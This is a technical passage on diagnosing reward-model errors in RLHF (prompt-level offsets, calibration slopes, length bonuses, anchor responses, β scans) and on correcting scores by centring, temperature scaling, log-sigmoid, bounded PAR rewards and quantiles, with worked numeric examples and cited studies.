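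M_W is the average variance within prompts, and M_B is n times the variance of the prompt means. The estimate is negative if the prompt means vary less than they would by chance. For the six true scores above, it is −0.26, and adding 3 to the second prompt's scores raises it to 0.74.

The share means little until one compares it with the share for human ratings of the same responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured both:

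| Dataset | Human ratings | Open reward models and judges | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (6 models) | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (18 models) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

On both datasets, the share of variance that lies between prompts is larger for the models' scores than for the human ratings, as expected if the models have prompt-level offsets. But some of the difference may come from the ratings. In HelpSteer, a single annotator rated each response, and the resulting noise inflates the variance within prompts. Dividing the human share by an estimate of the ratings' reliability corrects for this and gives a share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the estimate. At 0.55, noise would account for most of the difference. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated a prompt's two responses one after the other, so they may have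 graded each relative to the other, which would hide real differences between prompts.

Compressed gaps within prompts can also produce a high share of variance between prompts. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 within prompts and 0.33 between them, so the share is 0.25. If a reward model halves the gaps within prompts but gets every prompt mean right, the share rises to 0.57 without any offset. The share also depends on how one reads out the score. For a judge based on Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.32 with the expected grade and 0.46 with the grades converted to ranks, although both scores order the responses identically.

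If the share is too high, the next step is to check whether the prompt means track quality at all. The model's mean and the human mean should come from different responses to the same prompt, because one unusually good response would otherwise raise both. On HelpSteer, using different responses lowered the correlation between the two means from 0.40–0.58 to 0.22–0.31 across the six main reward models. Human means from separate halves of the responses had a correlation of only 0.38 with each other, so the reward models came fairly close to what such noisy ratings allow.

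### Step 2: fit the calibration slope

For each comparison, put the two responses in random order and let Δ be the first one's score minus the second's. Logistic regression then finds the k that best fits

P(annotator picks the first response) = σ(k · Δ).

This k is the calibration slope. If the reward model multiplies true gaps by a, the true gap is Δ/a, so k = 1/a. A slope of 1 means the model's gaps match the choice probabilities, a slope below 1 means the model stretches the true gaps, and a slope above 1 means it compresses them.

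Suppose a reward model scores two responses 2 apart, which predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring one 88 per cent of the time, but they choose it 73 per cent of the time. The log odds of 73 per cent are 1. Dividing by the model's gap of 2 gives a slope of 0.5, so the model's gap is twice the true one. If annotators had chosen the higher-scoring response 98 per cent of the time, the log odds would have been 4 and the slope 2.

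The estimate is imprecise when there are few comparisons. For an accurate reward model and pairs with a gap of 2, the standard error is about 0.1 with 240 comparisons and more than 0.3 with 20. The comparisons should also be absent from the training data, because a model that has memorised its training labels will seem better calibrated on them than it is. Lin and colleagues removed 2,245 of their 24,806 test pairs because the same prompts appeared elsewhere in their data.

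Many developers already fit this slope when they use temperature scaling or Platt scaling to correct predicted probabilities. Temperature scaling replaces Δ with Δ/T and chooses the T that makes the observed choices most likely, so T is 1/k. Platt scaling fits σ(kΔ + m), where the constant m allows the predicted probability to differ from 50 per cent when two responses have equal scores. The fitted T or k also measures the scale error.

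Lin and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of their reward models on 11,026 pairs and tested the results on 11,535 others. Before fitting, the average gaps of the models trained with the plain pairwise loss differed by up to 18 per cent. Afterwards, these models' average loss per comparison was between 0.513 and 0.515, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Fitting one temperature per model removed nearly all of the difference in how well they predicted choices, so the models had differed mostly in scale.

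*WildReward* applies Platt scaling to score gaps on the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, fitting k and m on half of the pairs and testing on the rest. It reports the expected calibration error. To calculate this, one sorts the predictions into bins by predicted probability and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |f_b − p_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, p_b is their average predicted probability and f_b is how often they came true. The error was 2.76 per cent for WildReward and 8.81 per cent for ArmoRM.

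Platt scaling had already removed any global scale error from both figures, so they measure only how far the relation between gaps and choices departs from a logistic curve. The error after fitting can be low even if the original gaps were the wrong size.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, calculated the same kind of calibration error for reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four candidate responses to most prompts. They took the probability that a response is the best to be exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four, which extends the Bradley-Terry model beyond pairs. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. Some relation is inevitable, because the calibration error of a model that is nearly certain of every choice depends almost entirely on its error rate. Calibration error also has no sign, so unlike the slope, it cannot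 distinguish stretched gaps from compressed ones.

### What else moves the slope

A slope of 0.5 does not prove that the reward model is wrong. An accurate reward model would have the same slope if the test annotators were twice as inconsistent as the group that defines the scale, because choices alone cannot separate the scale of the scores from the annotators' consistency.

To tell whether a difference in slope comes from the reward model or the annotators, a developer can hold one fixed and vary the other. If two reward models have different slopes on the same comparisons, the difference must come from the reward models. If one reward model has a slope of 1 with experts and 0.5 with crowd workers on the same pairs, the difference must come from the annotators. The developer still has to decide which group's choices the scores should match.

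How the pairs in a dataset are selected can also change the slope. Suppose a benchmark keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree, and each annotator independently picks the better response 73 per cent of the time. Among the pairs that remain, the odds that the better response won are the cube of the odds for one annotator. The log odds therefore rise from 1 to 3, and the better response wins 95 per cent of the time. An accurate reward model would have a slope of 3 on this benchmark, as if it had compressed every gap to a third of its true size.

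### Step 3: fit the slope by group

A single slope can hide opposite errors. Suppose every pair has a true gap of 1, but the reward model reports a gap of 2 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. The slopes for the two halves are 0.5 and 2. A pooled regression gives 0.60, because pairs with large reported gaps influence the fit most. A developer who used this slope to correct the rewards would shrink every gap, including those that are already too small.

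Most datasets have too few comparisons to fit a slope for each prompt, so one has to group prompts by a feature known in advance, such as topic, length or difficulty. Slopes that differ between groups suggest a prompt-level scale error, provided the same annotators judged all the groups. Even then, the slopes may differ because annotators are less consistent on some topics. Having experts check a sample from each group helps to tell whether annotators disagree because the comparisons are hard or because their tastes differ.

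Sorting the pairs by the size of the reported gap helps distinguish a global scale error from random mistakes in the test labels. A global scale error gives the same slope at every gap size, while random label mistakes make the slope fall as the gap grows. For example, if 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, an accurate reward model has a slope of 0.78 on gaps of 1, 0.71 on gaps of 2 and 0.51 on gaps of 4. A slope that falls in this way is a reason to recheck the labels before changing the scores.

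Measuring accuracy by gap size is a useful first check. In *WildReward*, keeping only pairs with a gap above 0.2 retained about half of the pairs and raised accuracy to 87 per cent, from 77 or 78 per cent overall depending on model size. Accuracy on the discarded half must therefore have been a little under 70 per cent. Pairs with larger gaps were clearly ranked more accurately, but this would be true at any scale, so the pattern alone does not show whether the scale is wrong.

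Sorting pairs by their average score instead reveals saturation. In the earlier logistic example, the slope is about 5 for a pair with true scores of 0 and 2, and about 129 for a pair with true scores of 4 and 6. A slope that rises steeply among the highest-scoring pairs means that the model scores its best responses too close together.

With absolute outcomes, such as whether each solution was correct, one can measure the distortion across the whole range of scores. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, and includes temperature scaling and isotonic regression among its baselines. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses all scores by one factor. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing step function from scores to success rates, so it can also capture saturation. If one plots the log odds of the fitted success rates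 against the scores, the curve is steep where the model compresses differences and shallow where it stretches them. But isotonic regression preserves the model's ordering, so it cannot correct a length bonus that puts responses in the wrong order.

### Step 4: add features to the regression

A response-dependent offset can look exactly like a scale error. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point per hundred tokens to an otherwise accurate score. In every test pair, one response is 1 point better and one is a hundred tokens longer, and the better response is the longer one half of the time. The reported gap is 2 when the better response is longer and 0 when it is shorter, because the length bonus then cancels the difference in quality. Annotators pick the better response 73 per cent of the time in both cases. Pairs with a gap of 0 do not affect the estimate of k, so the fitted slope is 0.5, as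 it would be if the model had doubled every difference in quality.

Adding the difference in length, ΔL, to the regression resolves this:

P(annotator picks the first response) = σ(k · Δ + m · ΔL).

If the learned score is a·r + c·L, then k = 1/a and m = −c/a. In the example, the regression gives k = 1 and m = −1 per hundred tokens, so the scale is correct and the length bonus is 1 point per hundred tokens. In general, −m/k is the bonus in the reward model's points and −m is the bonus in true points. The regression can include other features in the same way, such as the number of bullet points or agreement with the user's opinion.

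The coefficient m measures how much more the reward model favours length than the annotators do. If both favour padding equally, m is zero, and only annotators instructed or trained to ignore padding will expose the bias. One can also regress the scores themselves on features, as Lamparth and colleagues do to define how much a reward relies on each feature. This shows which features change the score, but not whether quality changes too. Lamparth and colleagues also note that prompt-level offsets change the basic version of this measure, so one should subtract each prompt's mean first.

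Editing responses gives more direct evidence than comparing responses that happen to differ. For example, one can add a heading to a response, score it again and record the change. These changes grow with the scale of the scores, so comparing models requires correcting for scale first. Lin and colleagues edited responses to change their length, sentiment and agreement with the user. The edits moved scores less for one type of model trained on soft targets than for ordinary models, by about 10 per cent of an average gap. When they multiplied the ordinary models' scores by a constant to make the average gaps equal, the difference fell to 1.6 per cent, small enough to be chance. Of the six types of model they checked in this way, only one was reliably less sensitive both to these edits and to changes in formatting.

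### Step 5: score anchor responses

None of the comparisons so far can reveal a prompt's offset, which cancels whenever both responses answer the same prompt. An anchor is a fixed response whose quality is known on a scale that applies to every prompt. If two anchors for prompt x have true qualities q₁ and q₂ and the reward model gives them s₁ and s₂, then

a(x) = (s₂ − s₁) / (q₂ − q₁) and b(x) = s₁ − a(x) · q₁.

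For example, if anchors of quality 0 and 2 receive scores of 3 and 4, this implies a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 3. A single anchor can't separate scale from offset. Using several anchors at each level also helps average out errors specific to one response.

The hard part is obtaining anchor responses of known quality. For mathematics or code, a developer can use one verified solution and one with a known fault. For open-ended tasks, people need to rate the anchors by the same written standard on every prompt, and the measured offsets are only as meaningful as that standard. The two anchors should have similar length and style, or a length bonus will look like a scale error.

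Anchors also need to resemble the responses that the reward model will score in use. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the same polite non-answer under every HelpSteer2 prompt. Such a reply is about equally useless everywhere, so differences in its score across prompts should mostly be offsets. But the correlation between its score and the mean score of a prompt's real responses ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across the six main reward models. An offset measured on a non-answer is evidently a poor estimate of the offset on real answers.

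It is also unsafe to use generated responses as anchors without rating them, because their mean score reflects how well the model that generated them handles the prompt as well as the reward model's offset. When the same researchers centred scores on generated references, replacing twelve references from two language models with six from only one of them changed 9 to 25 per cent of the responses selected. Replacing the twelve with six drawn equally from both models changed only 3 to 6 per cent.

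If anchors are too expensive, absolute labels on ordinary responses can at least show whether scores are comparable across prompts. WildReward used 948 responses that users had received well or badly, and measured the probability that a well-received response outscored a badly received one, regardless of their prompts. Its model did significantly better than reward models trained on comparisons. The test favoured it somewhat, because the labels came from the same kind of conversations and labelling process as its training data. The measure also doesn't separate offsets from ranking errors, so it cannot replace anchors when the size of an offset matters.

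### Step 6: scan β

The next test is whether changing β could repair the error. One trains policies at several values of β, measures their quality with ratings that do not come from the reward model, and plots quality against KL divergence. These are the exact results for A, B and C with a uniform reference policy, with KL divergence first and average true score second:

| β | True scores | Doubled scores | 1.5 added to B |
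|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08, 1.32 | 0.27, 1.58 | 0.11, 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.27, 1.58 | 0.66, 1.85 | 0.27, 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.66, 1.85 | 1.01, 1.98 | 0.49, 1.26 |

Doubling the scores produces points further along the same curve as the true scores. Adding a bonus for B produces a different curve, which lies lower and eventually turns down.

If true quality falls as β falls, the reward model has a response-dependent error, at least for policies near their optimum. Let r̂ be the learned score and r the true one. As 1/β increases, the average true score under the optimal policy changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r and r̂ under that policy. If r̂ = a(x)·r + b(x), this covariance is a(x) times the variance of r, which is never negative, so the average true score cannot fall. A curve that is low but keeps rising is ambiguous, because a prompt-level scale error can also cause it.

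Training a policy for each β takes a lot of compute, but reweighting samples from the reference policy can estimate the results without training. An evaluator samples, say, 64 responses per prompt, has them rated once, and gives each a weight w proportional to exp(r̂/β). The weighted average rating estimates the policy's quality, and the sum of w · log(64w) estimates its KL divergence from the reference policy. Replacing r̂ in the weights with a second, independent set of ratings gives a curve for comparison. The method works only for mild optimisation, because the estimated divergence cannot exceed log 64, or about 4.2, and becomes unreliable well below that limit, once a few responses carry most of the weight.

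### Step 7: repeat on the trained policy's responses

A reward model can pass all these tests on one set of responses and fail them on the responses that training produces. For the earlier reward model that can learn only straight lines, the calibration slope for similar responses falls from 1 near z = 0, where the policy starts, to 0.5 near z = 1 and 0 near z = 2. A developer who measured the slope only on the starting policy's responses would miss the error.

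Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it. They recommend testing with at least two reference policies, under best-of-n or policy training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

The repeat needs more data than the original test because a trained policy's responses often have similar scores, and comparisons with small score gaps provide little information about the slope. Estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 240 comparisons when the gaps are 2, but about 1,700 when they are 0.5. Including some of the reference policy's responses widens the gaps, but the slope then partly describes responses that the trained policy no longer gives.

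### Symptoms by type of error

| Cause | Variance share | Calibration slope | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global offset | Unchanged | 1 | All anchors are off by the same amount |
| Prompt-level offset | Usually too high | 1 | Anchors are off by different amounts on different prompts |
| Response-dependent offset | Either direction | Often below 1 | A feature has a non-zero coefficient, or quality falls as β falls |
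| Global scale error | Unchanged if prompt means scale too | 1/a in every group | The β scan moves along the accurate curve |
| Prompt-level scale error | Either direction | Differs between prompt groups | Gaps between anchors vary by prompt |
| Saturation | Either direction | Rises among high-scoring pairs | Success rates climb steeply near the top score |
| Inconsistent test annotators | Unchanged | Below 1 | The slope rises with more consistent annotators |
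| Random label mistakes | Unchanged | Falls as gaps grow | Relabelling raises the slope on large gaps |

### A diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose a reward model's score is 2r + L + b(x), where r is true quality, L is length in hundreds of tokens, and b(x) is −3 for coding prompts and 0 for all others. Half the prompts are about coding, and length is unrelated to quality, but the developer doesn't know any of this.

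Careful ratings have a variance of 1 within prompts and 0.25 between them, so the between-prompt share of the total variance is 0.20. Response length also has a variance of 1 within prompts, but its average is the same for every prompt, so its share is 0. The share for the reward model's scores is 0.39, which is higher than for either. This suggests that the scores contain prompt-level offsets, though the model could also have compressed the gaps between responses to the same prompt.

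The developer next collects comparisons in which one response is 1 point better. The better response is a hundred tokens longer in half of the pairs and a hundred tokens shorter in the rest. The reward model scores the better response 3 points higher in the first half and 1 point higher in the second, so it ranks every pair correctly. Annotators pick the better response 73 per cent of the time in both halves, and the calibration slope is 0.41. If the developer treated this slope as a scale error, they would conclude that the gaps are 2.4 times too large.

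Coding and other prompts have the same slope, which rules out a scale error that differs between them. But the slope is 1 for gaps of 1 and only 0.33 for gaps of 3. Random label mistakes could cause this drop, but the developer has a sample relabelled and finds few. Adding length to the regression then gives k = 0.5 and m = −0.5, which fits the data at both gap sizes exactly. The true scale factor is 1/0.5 = 2, and the length bonus is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point per hundred tokens.

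The anchors are all 200 tokens long, with qualities of 0 and 2. They score 2 and 6 on general prompts and −1 and 3 on coding prompts. In both groups, a quality difference of 2 produces a score difference of 4, which confirms the scale factor of 2. After subtracting the 2 points that each anchor gets for its length, the developer finds an offset of 0 on general prompts and −3 on coding prompts.

For the β scan, we assume that quality and length are normally distributed within each prompt. At a KL divergence of 2, training on these scores raises true quality by 1.79 points and makes responses about 90 tokens longer. Without the length bonus, training to the same divergence would raise quality by 2.00 points. Doubling β corrects the scale, but the policy still gains less quality at a given divergence than it would without the length bonus.

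Finally, the developer compares the trained policy's responses and gets k = 0.5 and m = −0.8. The scale factor is still 2, but the length bonus has grown to 1.6 points per hundred tokens, perhaps because the extra text is now mostly padding that annotators dislike. Subtracting the 1 point per hundred tokens measured before training would leave more than a third of the bonus in place.

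## Centring and recalibrating scores before they are used

A developer who knows what is wrong with a finished reward model can often correct its scores without retraining it. The usual corrections subtract a number from each score, divide it by a number, or apply a nonlinear function to it. For any one prompt, each correction is an increasing function of the score, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking of the responses. These corrections therefore cannot fully remove offsets that depend on the response, such as a length bonus.

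This table shows which errors each correction removes:

| Correction | Global offset | Prompt-level offset | Response-dependent offset | Global scale error | Prompt-level scale error | Response-dependent scale error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract one constant | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Subtract each prompt's reference mean | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Divide by one temperature | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
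| Divide by a temperature for each group of prompts | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Sigmoid or log-sigmoid of the centred score | Yes | Yes | Caps the gain from it | No | No | No |
| Quantile among reference responses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If the order survives |

### Subtracting one constant

The simplest correction is to score a set of reference responses and subtract their average from every score, as the InstructGPT developers did with labellers' demonstrations. A score of zero then means that a response is as good as the average reference response. This helps when a global offset does harm, for example when a developer clips the scores or gives unfinished responses a fixed score of −1.

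The correction needs few references. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and responses, 400 references, each for a different prompt, are enough to estimate the constant with a standard error of 0.05. However, the zero point depends on who wrote the references. A pass mark chosen with experts' demonstrations as references is too strict or too lenient if a language model's drafts replace them.

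*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends centring scores by subtracting the policy's average score for each prompt. It states that a setting in the TRL training library implements this, but that setting adds a penalty on non-zero mean rewards to the reward model's training loss. The penalty pushes the means towards zero without ensuring they reach it, and it has no effect on a reward model that is already trained.

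### Subtracting each prompt's reference mean

To remove prompt-level offsets, one needs references for every prompt. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled k responses to each prompt from the language model before reinforcement learning began. During PPO training they used the contrastive reward

r(x,y) − (1/k) Σ_j r(x,y_j),

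where y_1, …, y_k are the stored responses. Any offset b(x) appears in both terms and cancels, while the gaps between responses stay as they were.

GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to those from plain PPO on four test sets, with wins exceeding losses by 7 to 27 percentage points. It is hard to credit the subtraction alone for this. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by

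λ = (running mean of the raw reward) / (running mean of the contrastive reward),

to bring it back to the original scale. But a ratio of means depends on the offset. If the raw rewards average 2 and the contrastive ones 0.5, λ is 4. Adding 5 to every raw score raises λ to 14, so the effective KL coefficient falls from β/4 to β/14. The global offset that the subtraction removed thus returns as a scale error. Early in training the problem is worse, because the contrastive rewards average close to zero.

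Shen and colleagues also argue that their method reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In their proof, scores are either 0 or 1, and the expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, where c₀ is the chance that a bad response scores 1 and c₁ is the chance that a good one scores 0. But the gap between the average raw scores of good and bad responses already equals this factor before any subtraction, because good responses average 1 − c₁ and bad ones average c₀.

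Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They centred the rewards and changed nothing else, and the resulting policies were no better than those trained on raw rewards. They point out that centring does not change the optimum of KL-regularised training. Any benefit must therefore come from steadier updates, and its size depends on how well the training algorithm already handles offsets.

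### What a small reference set costs

The mean score of k references differs from the prompt's true mean score by about s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. For the earlier responses A, B and C, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, s is 0.82. The error is about 0.82 with one reference, 0.41 with four and 0.10 with 64.

If the developer draws the references once and reuses them, this error adds the same offset to the score of every response to the prompt, which cannot change the optimum of KL-regularised training or the choice in best-of-n. Drawing a new reference for each response is riskier. With one new reference per response, B's centred score exceeds C's one time in nine and ties with it two times in nine.

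For PPO training, a few references seem to be enough. On one dialogue dataset, a separate reward model scored Shen and colleagues' policies higher than plain PPO on 49.2 per cent of 500 prompts with one reference, 52.4 per cent with three and 54.4 per cent with five. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the trend is suggestive at best.

The noise matters more when responses to different prompts compete. Suppose the scale is right and the references come from the same source as the responses. Before centring, the prompt-level error has the variance of the offsets. After centring, the offsets are gone, but so are the real differences in quality between prompts, and the noise in the reference means is added. Centring therefore reduces the error only if

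(variance of the offsets) > (variance of true prompt means) + s²/k.

If s² is 1 and the true means have a variance of 0.25, centring is justified only if the variance of the offsets is above 1.25 with one reference, 0.50 with four or 0.27 with 64. More references cannot lower this threshold below 0.25.

Measurements by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski are consistent with this. Centring lowered the quality of the responses selected from HelpSteer, and the loss shrank as references were added. The loss was 0.19 to 0.30 rating points with one of the other rated responses to each prompt as the reference, 0.14 to 0.23 with two, and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. If the loss is a constant plus a term proportional to the noise variance, it would be 0.10 to 0.17 with unlimited references, and a little under half of the loss with one reference was due to noise.

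A developer can limit the noise by shrinking each reference mean towards the average over all prompts. The weight on the prompt's own mean is

B = τ² / (τ² + s²/k),

where τ² is the real variance between prompt means. With twelve references, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski obtained weights of 0.96 to 0.98, so shrinkage hardly mattered. The same variances would give weights of about 0.67 to 0.80 with a single reference. Shrinkage guards only against noise, though, and does not stop centring from removing real differences between prompts.

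They also tried predicting ratings from the centred score and the prompt's reference mean, with a separate coefficient for each. In principle this can keep the useful part of the mean and discard the rest. On held-out prompts it changed the average rating of the selected responses by −0.011 to +0.018 compared with raw scores, which is no clear improvement.

### Learning the offset from the prompt

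A network can also learn to predict the offset, which avoids sampling references. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* after noticing that RLHF made their models favour particular formats regardless of the format specified in the prompt.

They trace this to training data in which every response has the requested format. If all responses to requests for academic papers are academic papers, comparing them cannot show how many points the format should add. The reward model may give academic papers a large bonus, which looks like a prompt-level offset on the training data. But during reinforcement learning, the policy may write an academic paper when the prompt asks for a brief. The bonus then applies to that response but not to its competitors, which makes it a response-dependent offset.

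Their method adds a linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt and outputs an estimate C of the prompt's mean score. Training adds

η · ( (r(x,y_c) − C)² + (r(x,y_r) − C)² )

to the pairwise loss, with η = 0.05 in the main experiments. The developer then subtracts C from each score before reinforcement learning.

Subtracting C cannot fix the problem they describe. C depends only on the prompt, because the network computes it before it processes the response, so subtracting it does not change how an academic paper ranks against a brief. Yet the ranking did change in one of their examples. The ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above the requested advertisement (−3.15), while the new model scored the advertisement (−4.19) above the article (−5.76). The change must have come from the extra training term.

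That term affects scale. For a single pair, the best C is the midpoint of the two scores, which makes the penalty η/2 times the squared gap. With η = 0.05, a true gap of 2 would shrink to about 1.4, and the gap for a pair with only one label would settle at about 2.1 instead of growing without limit. The method is therefore partly a training remedy for growing gaps, and a developer cannot apply it in full to a finished reward model.

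The results for policies based on Llama-2-7B were mixed:

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With offset removal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 3.09 | 2.98 |
| Reward model benchmark, chat | 89.7 | 74.0 |
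| Reward model benchmark, reasoning | 52.2 | 55.4 |

None of these benchmarks directly tests whether a policy follows a requested format. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra constraint lowers the reward model's accuracy. A version that also corrected for length did better, scoring 3.67 on MT-Bench, but that gain cannot be attributed to the offset.

### When dividing by a temperature only renames β

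The natural correction for a global scale error is to divide every score by T, the temperature fitted to held-out comparisons. For example, scores of 0, 2 and 4 with a fitted temperature of 2 become 0, 1 and 2. In KL-regularised training, this division has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by T. A developer who will try several values of β anyway therefore gains nothing from it, because the same policies appear at different values of β. The division also has no effect on ordinary best-of-n.

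The division is useful when something else depends on the score's unit. A developer may want to keep the same β after replacing the reward model, or to read score gaps as choice probabilities. Routing rules that subtract a cost from the score also need a stable unit, as do sums of several rewards and the nonlinear curves discussed below.

Fitting a separate temperature for each group of prompts can correct scale errors that a single change to β cannot. In the earlier example of a reward model that doubled the gaps on one prompt and halved them on another, temperatures of 2 and 0.5 would correct both errors exactly. In practice the groups are coarse, so the correction is only partial. A low slope may also come from annotators being inconsistent on that group's prompts, and dividing by the temperature would then distort gaps that were already right.

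### The log-sigmoid and why it needs centred scores

Linear corrections preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that this can be undesirable, because improving a poor response may matter more than making an excellent one slightly better. They start from a different goal, which is to sample from the language model's responses on condition that they are good. This target policy is

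π_target(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x,y)^(1/β).

The optimum of KL-regularised training has exp(u/β) in place of the last factor, where u is the reward. The two match if u = log P(good | x,y). If "good" means that an annotator would prefer the response to a reference response with score r_ref(x), the Bradley-Terry model gives

u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)).

This curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1 well below the reference, and it flattens above it. Suppose annotators would prefer one response to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. At β = 1, raw scores multiply the odds of the better response over the other by about 10, while transformed scores multiply them by only 1.01.

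Because the slope depends on the score, an offset no longer cancels. These are the results of applying the log-sigmoid to the running example with a uniform reference policy and β = 1:

| Scores for A, B, C | After the log-sigmoid | Average true score of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −0.693, −0.313, −0.127 | 1.18 |
| 5, 6, 7 | −0.007, −0.002, −0.001 | 1.00 |
| −5, −4, −3 | −5.007, −4.018, −3.049 | 1.56 |
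| −1, 0, 1 (centred on the prompt's mean) | −1.313, −0.693, −0.313 | 1.31 |

With an offset of 5, the gap between A and C is about a hundredth of what it would be without the offset, which leaves almost no signal for training. With an offset of −5, the curve is nearly straight, so the transformation barely changes the scores. Centring removes the offset, so the scores become −1, 0 and 1 in each case.

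The curve effectively turns an offset into a scale error. If every prompt had an offset of 5, lowering β to 0.01 would correct for it almost perfectly and bring the average true score back to 1.18. If the offset varied by prompt, each prompt would need its own β, and an error that is harmless in ordinary KL-regularised training would do real damage.

In experiments, applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred helpfulness scores produced worse policies than training on raw scores, while applying it to centred scores gave a higher win rate at every KL divergence tested. Centring the scores and then applying the log-sigmoid also reduced two shortcuts that policies had learned, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

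The choice of reference determines where the curve flattens. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of scores among the starting model's responses. To estimate this percentile, they sampled 64 responses per prompt, then trained two networks to predict the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores, assuming a normal distribution. Sampling for 22,000 prompts would take about 1.4 million responses.

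Centring doesn't correct the scale, and adjusting β can't fully correct it once the scores have passed through a log-sigmoid. Suppose a reward model stretches the centred scores −1, 0 and 1 to −10, 0 and 10. With raw scores, raising β from 1 to 10 would compensate exactly, keeping the odds of C over B at 2.72. After the log-sigmoid, those odds are 1.46 for the accurate scores at β = 1 but only 1.07 for the stretched scores at β = 10. Because the curve flattens above the reference, stretching the scores tenfold increases C's lead over B by much less than tenfold, which isn't enough to offset the higher β. A developer should therefore correct both the offset and the scale before applying the log-sigmoid.

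### Bounding the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid itself instead of its logarithm. Their reward, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR), is

(1/M) Σ_m σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_m)),

where y_1, …, y_M are reference responses. It is the average probability, according to the reward model, that an annotator would prefer the response to a reference, so it always lies between 0 and 1. They argue that large rewards destabilise PPO's value function and that very high scores are unreliable. In their tests, the predicted probability tracked the win rate given by a separate judge up to about 0.8 and then became less informative.

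Unlike the log-sigmoid, the sigmoid flattens on both sides. Centred scores of −5 and −4 are 0.99 apart after the log-sigmoid but only 0.01 apart after the sigmoid. PAR would therefore be a poor choice for prompts on which the policy started far below its references, but it takes its references from the starting policy, so most centred scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training a Gemma2-2B model with PPO for one epoch. A judge model compared each trained policy with the starting model:

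| Reward | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Subtract running mean, divide by running standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Subtract running minimum, divide by running range | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
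| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The second-best transformation only subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. If both values are fixed, it has the same optimum as the raw score with β multiplied by the range. The experiments used a very small β of 0.005, so a range of 20 points would raise the effective coefficient to 0.1. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also reduced reward hacking. Much of the gain over raw scores may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty rather than the shape of the curve. Comparing the two at matched KL divergences would settle this.

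The sigmoid's curve may still help in longer training. In a second epoch, the win rate fell for the policy trained on the range-scaled score but held steady for the one trained with PAR. Using one reference per prompt worked about as well as using ten. Applying the sigmoid to the uncentred score did much worse.

The benefits were smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt and has no value function. With Llama-3.1-8B, the final win rate was about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 with raw scores. With Qwen3-4B, it was about 0.81 with PAR and 0.84 without. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that it gives a developer more time to stop training before quality declines.

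### Replacing scores with quantiles

The most thorough correction discards the size of the gaps between scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with its quantile, the probability that the response outscores a random response from the reference policy, counting ties as half. In the running example with equally likely responses, A, B and C receive 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. These values are the same whether the scores are 5, 6 and 7 or 0, 2 and 4, because applying any increasing function to the scores leaves the quantiles unchanged. The method also removes the effect of saturation, provided no responses have become tied. It does not correct a bonus that puts B above C, which swaps their quantiles.

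However, the quantiles do not show how much better one response is than another. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 would also become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. A prompt on which all responses are about equally good therefore affects the policy as much as one on which they differ greatly. This is intended if the goal is to maximise the win rate against the reference policy, which depends only on how often the new policy's responses are better. If the goal is to raise average quality, it introduces a prompt-level scale error.

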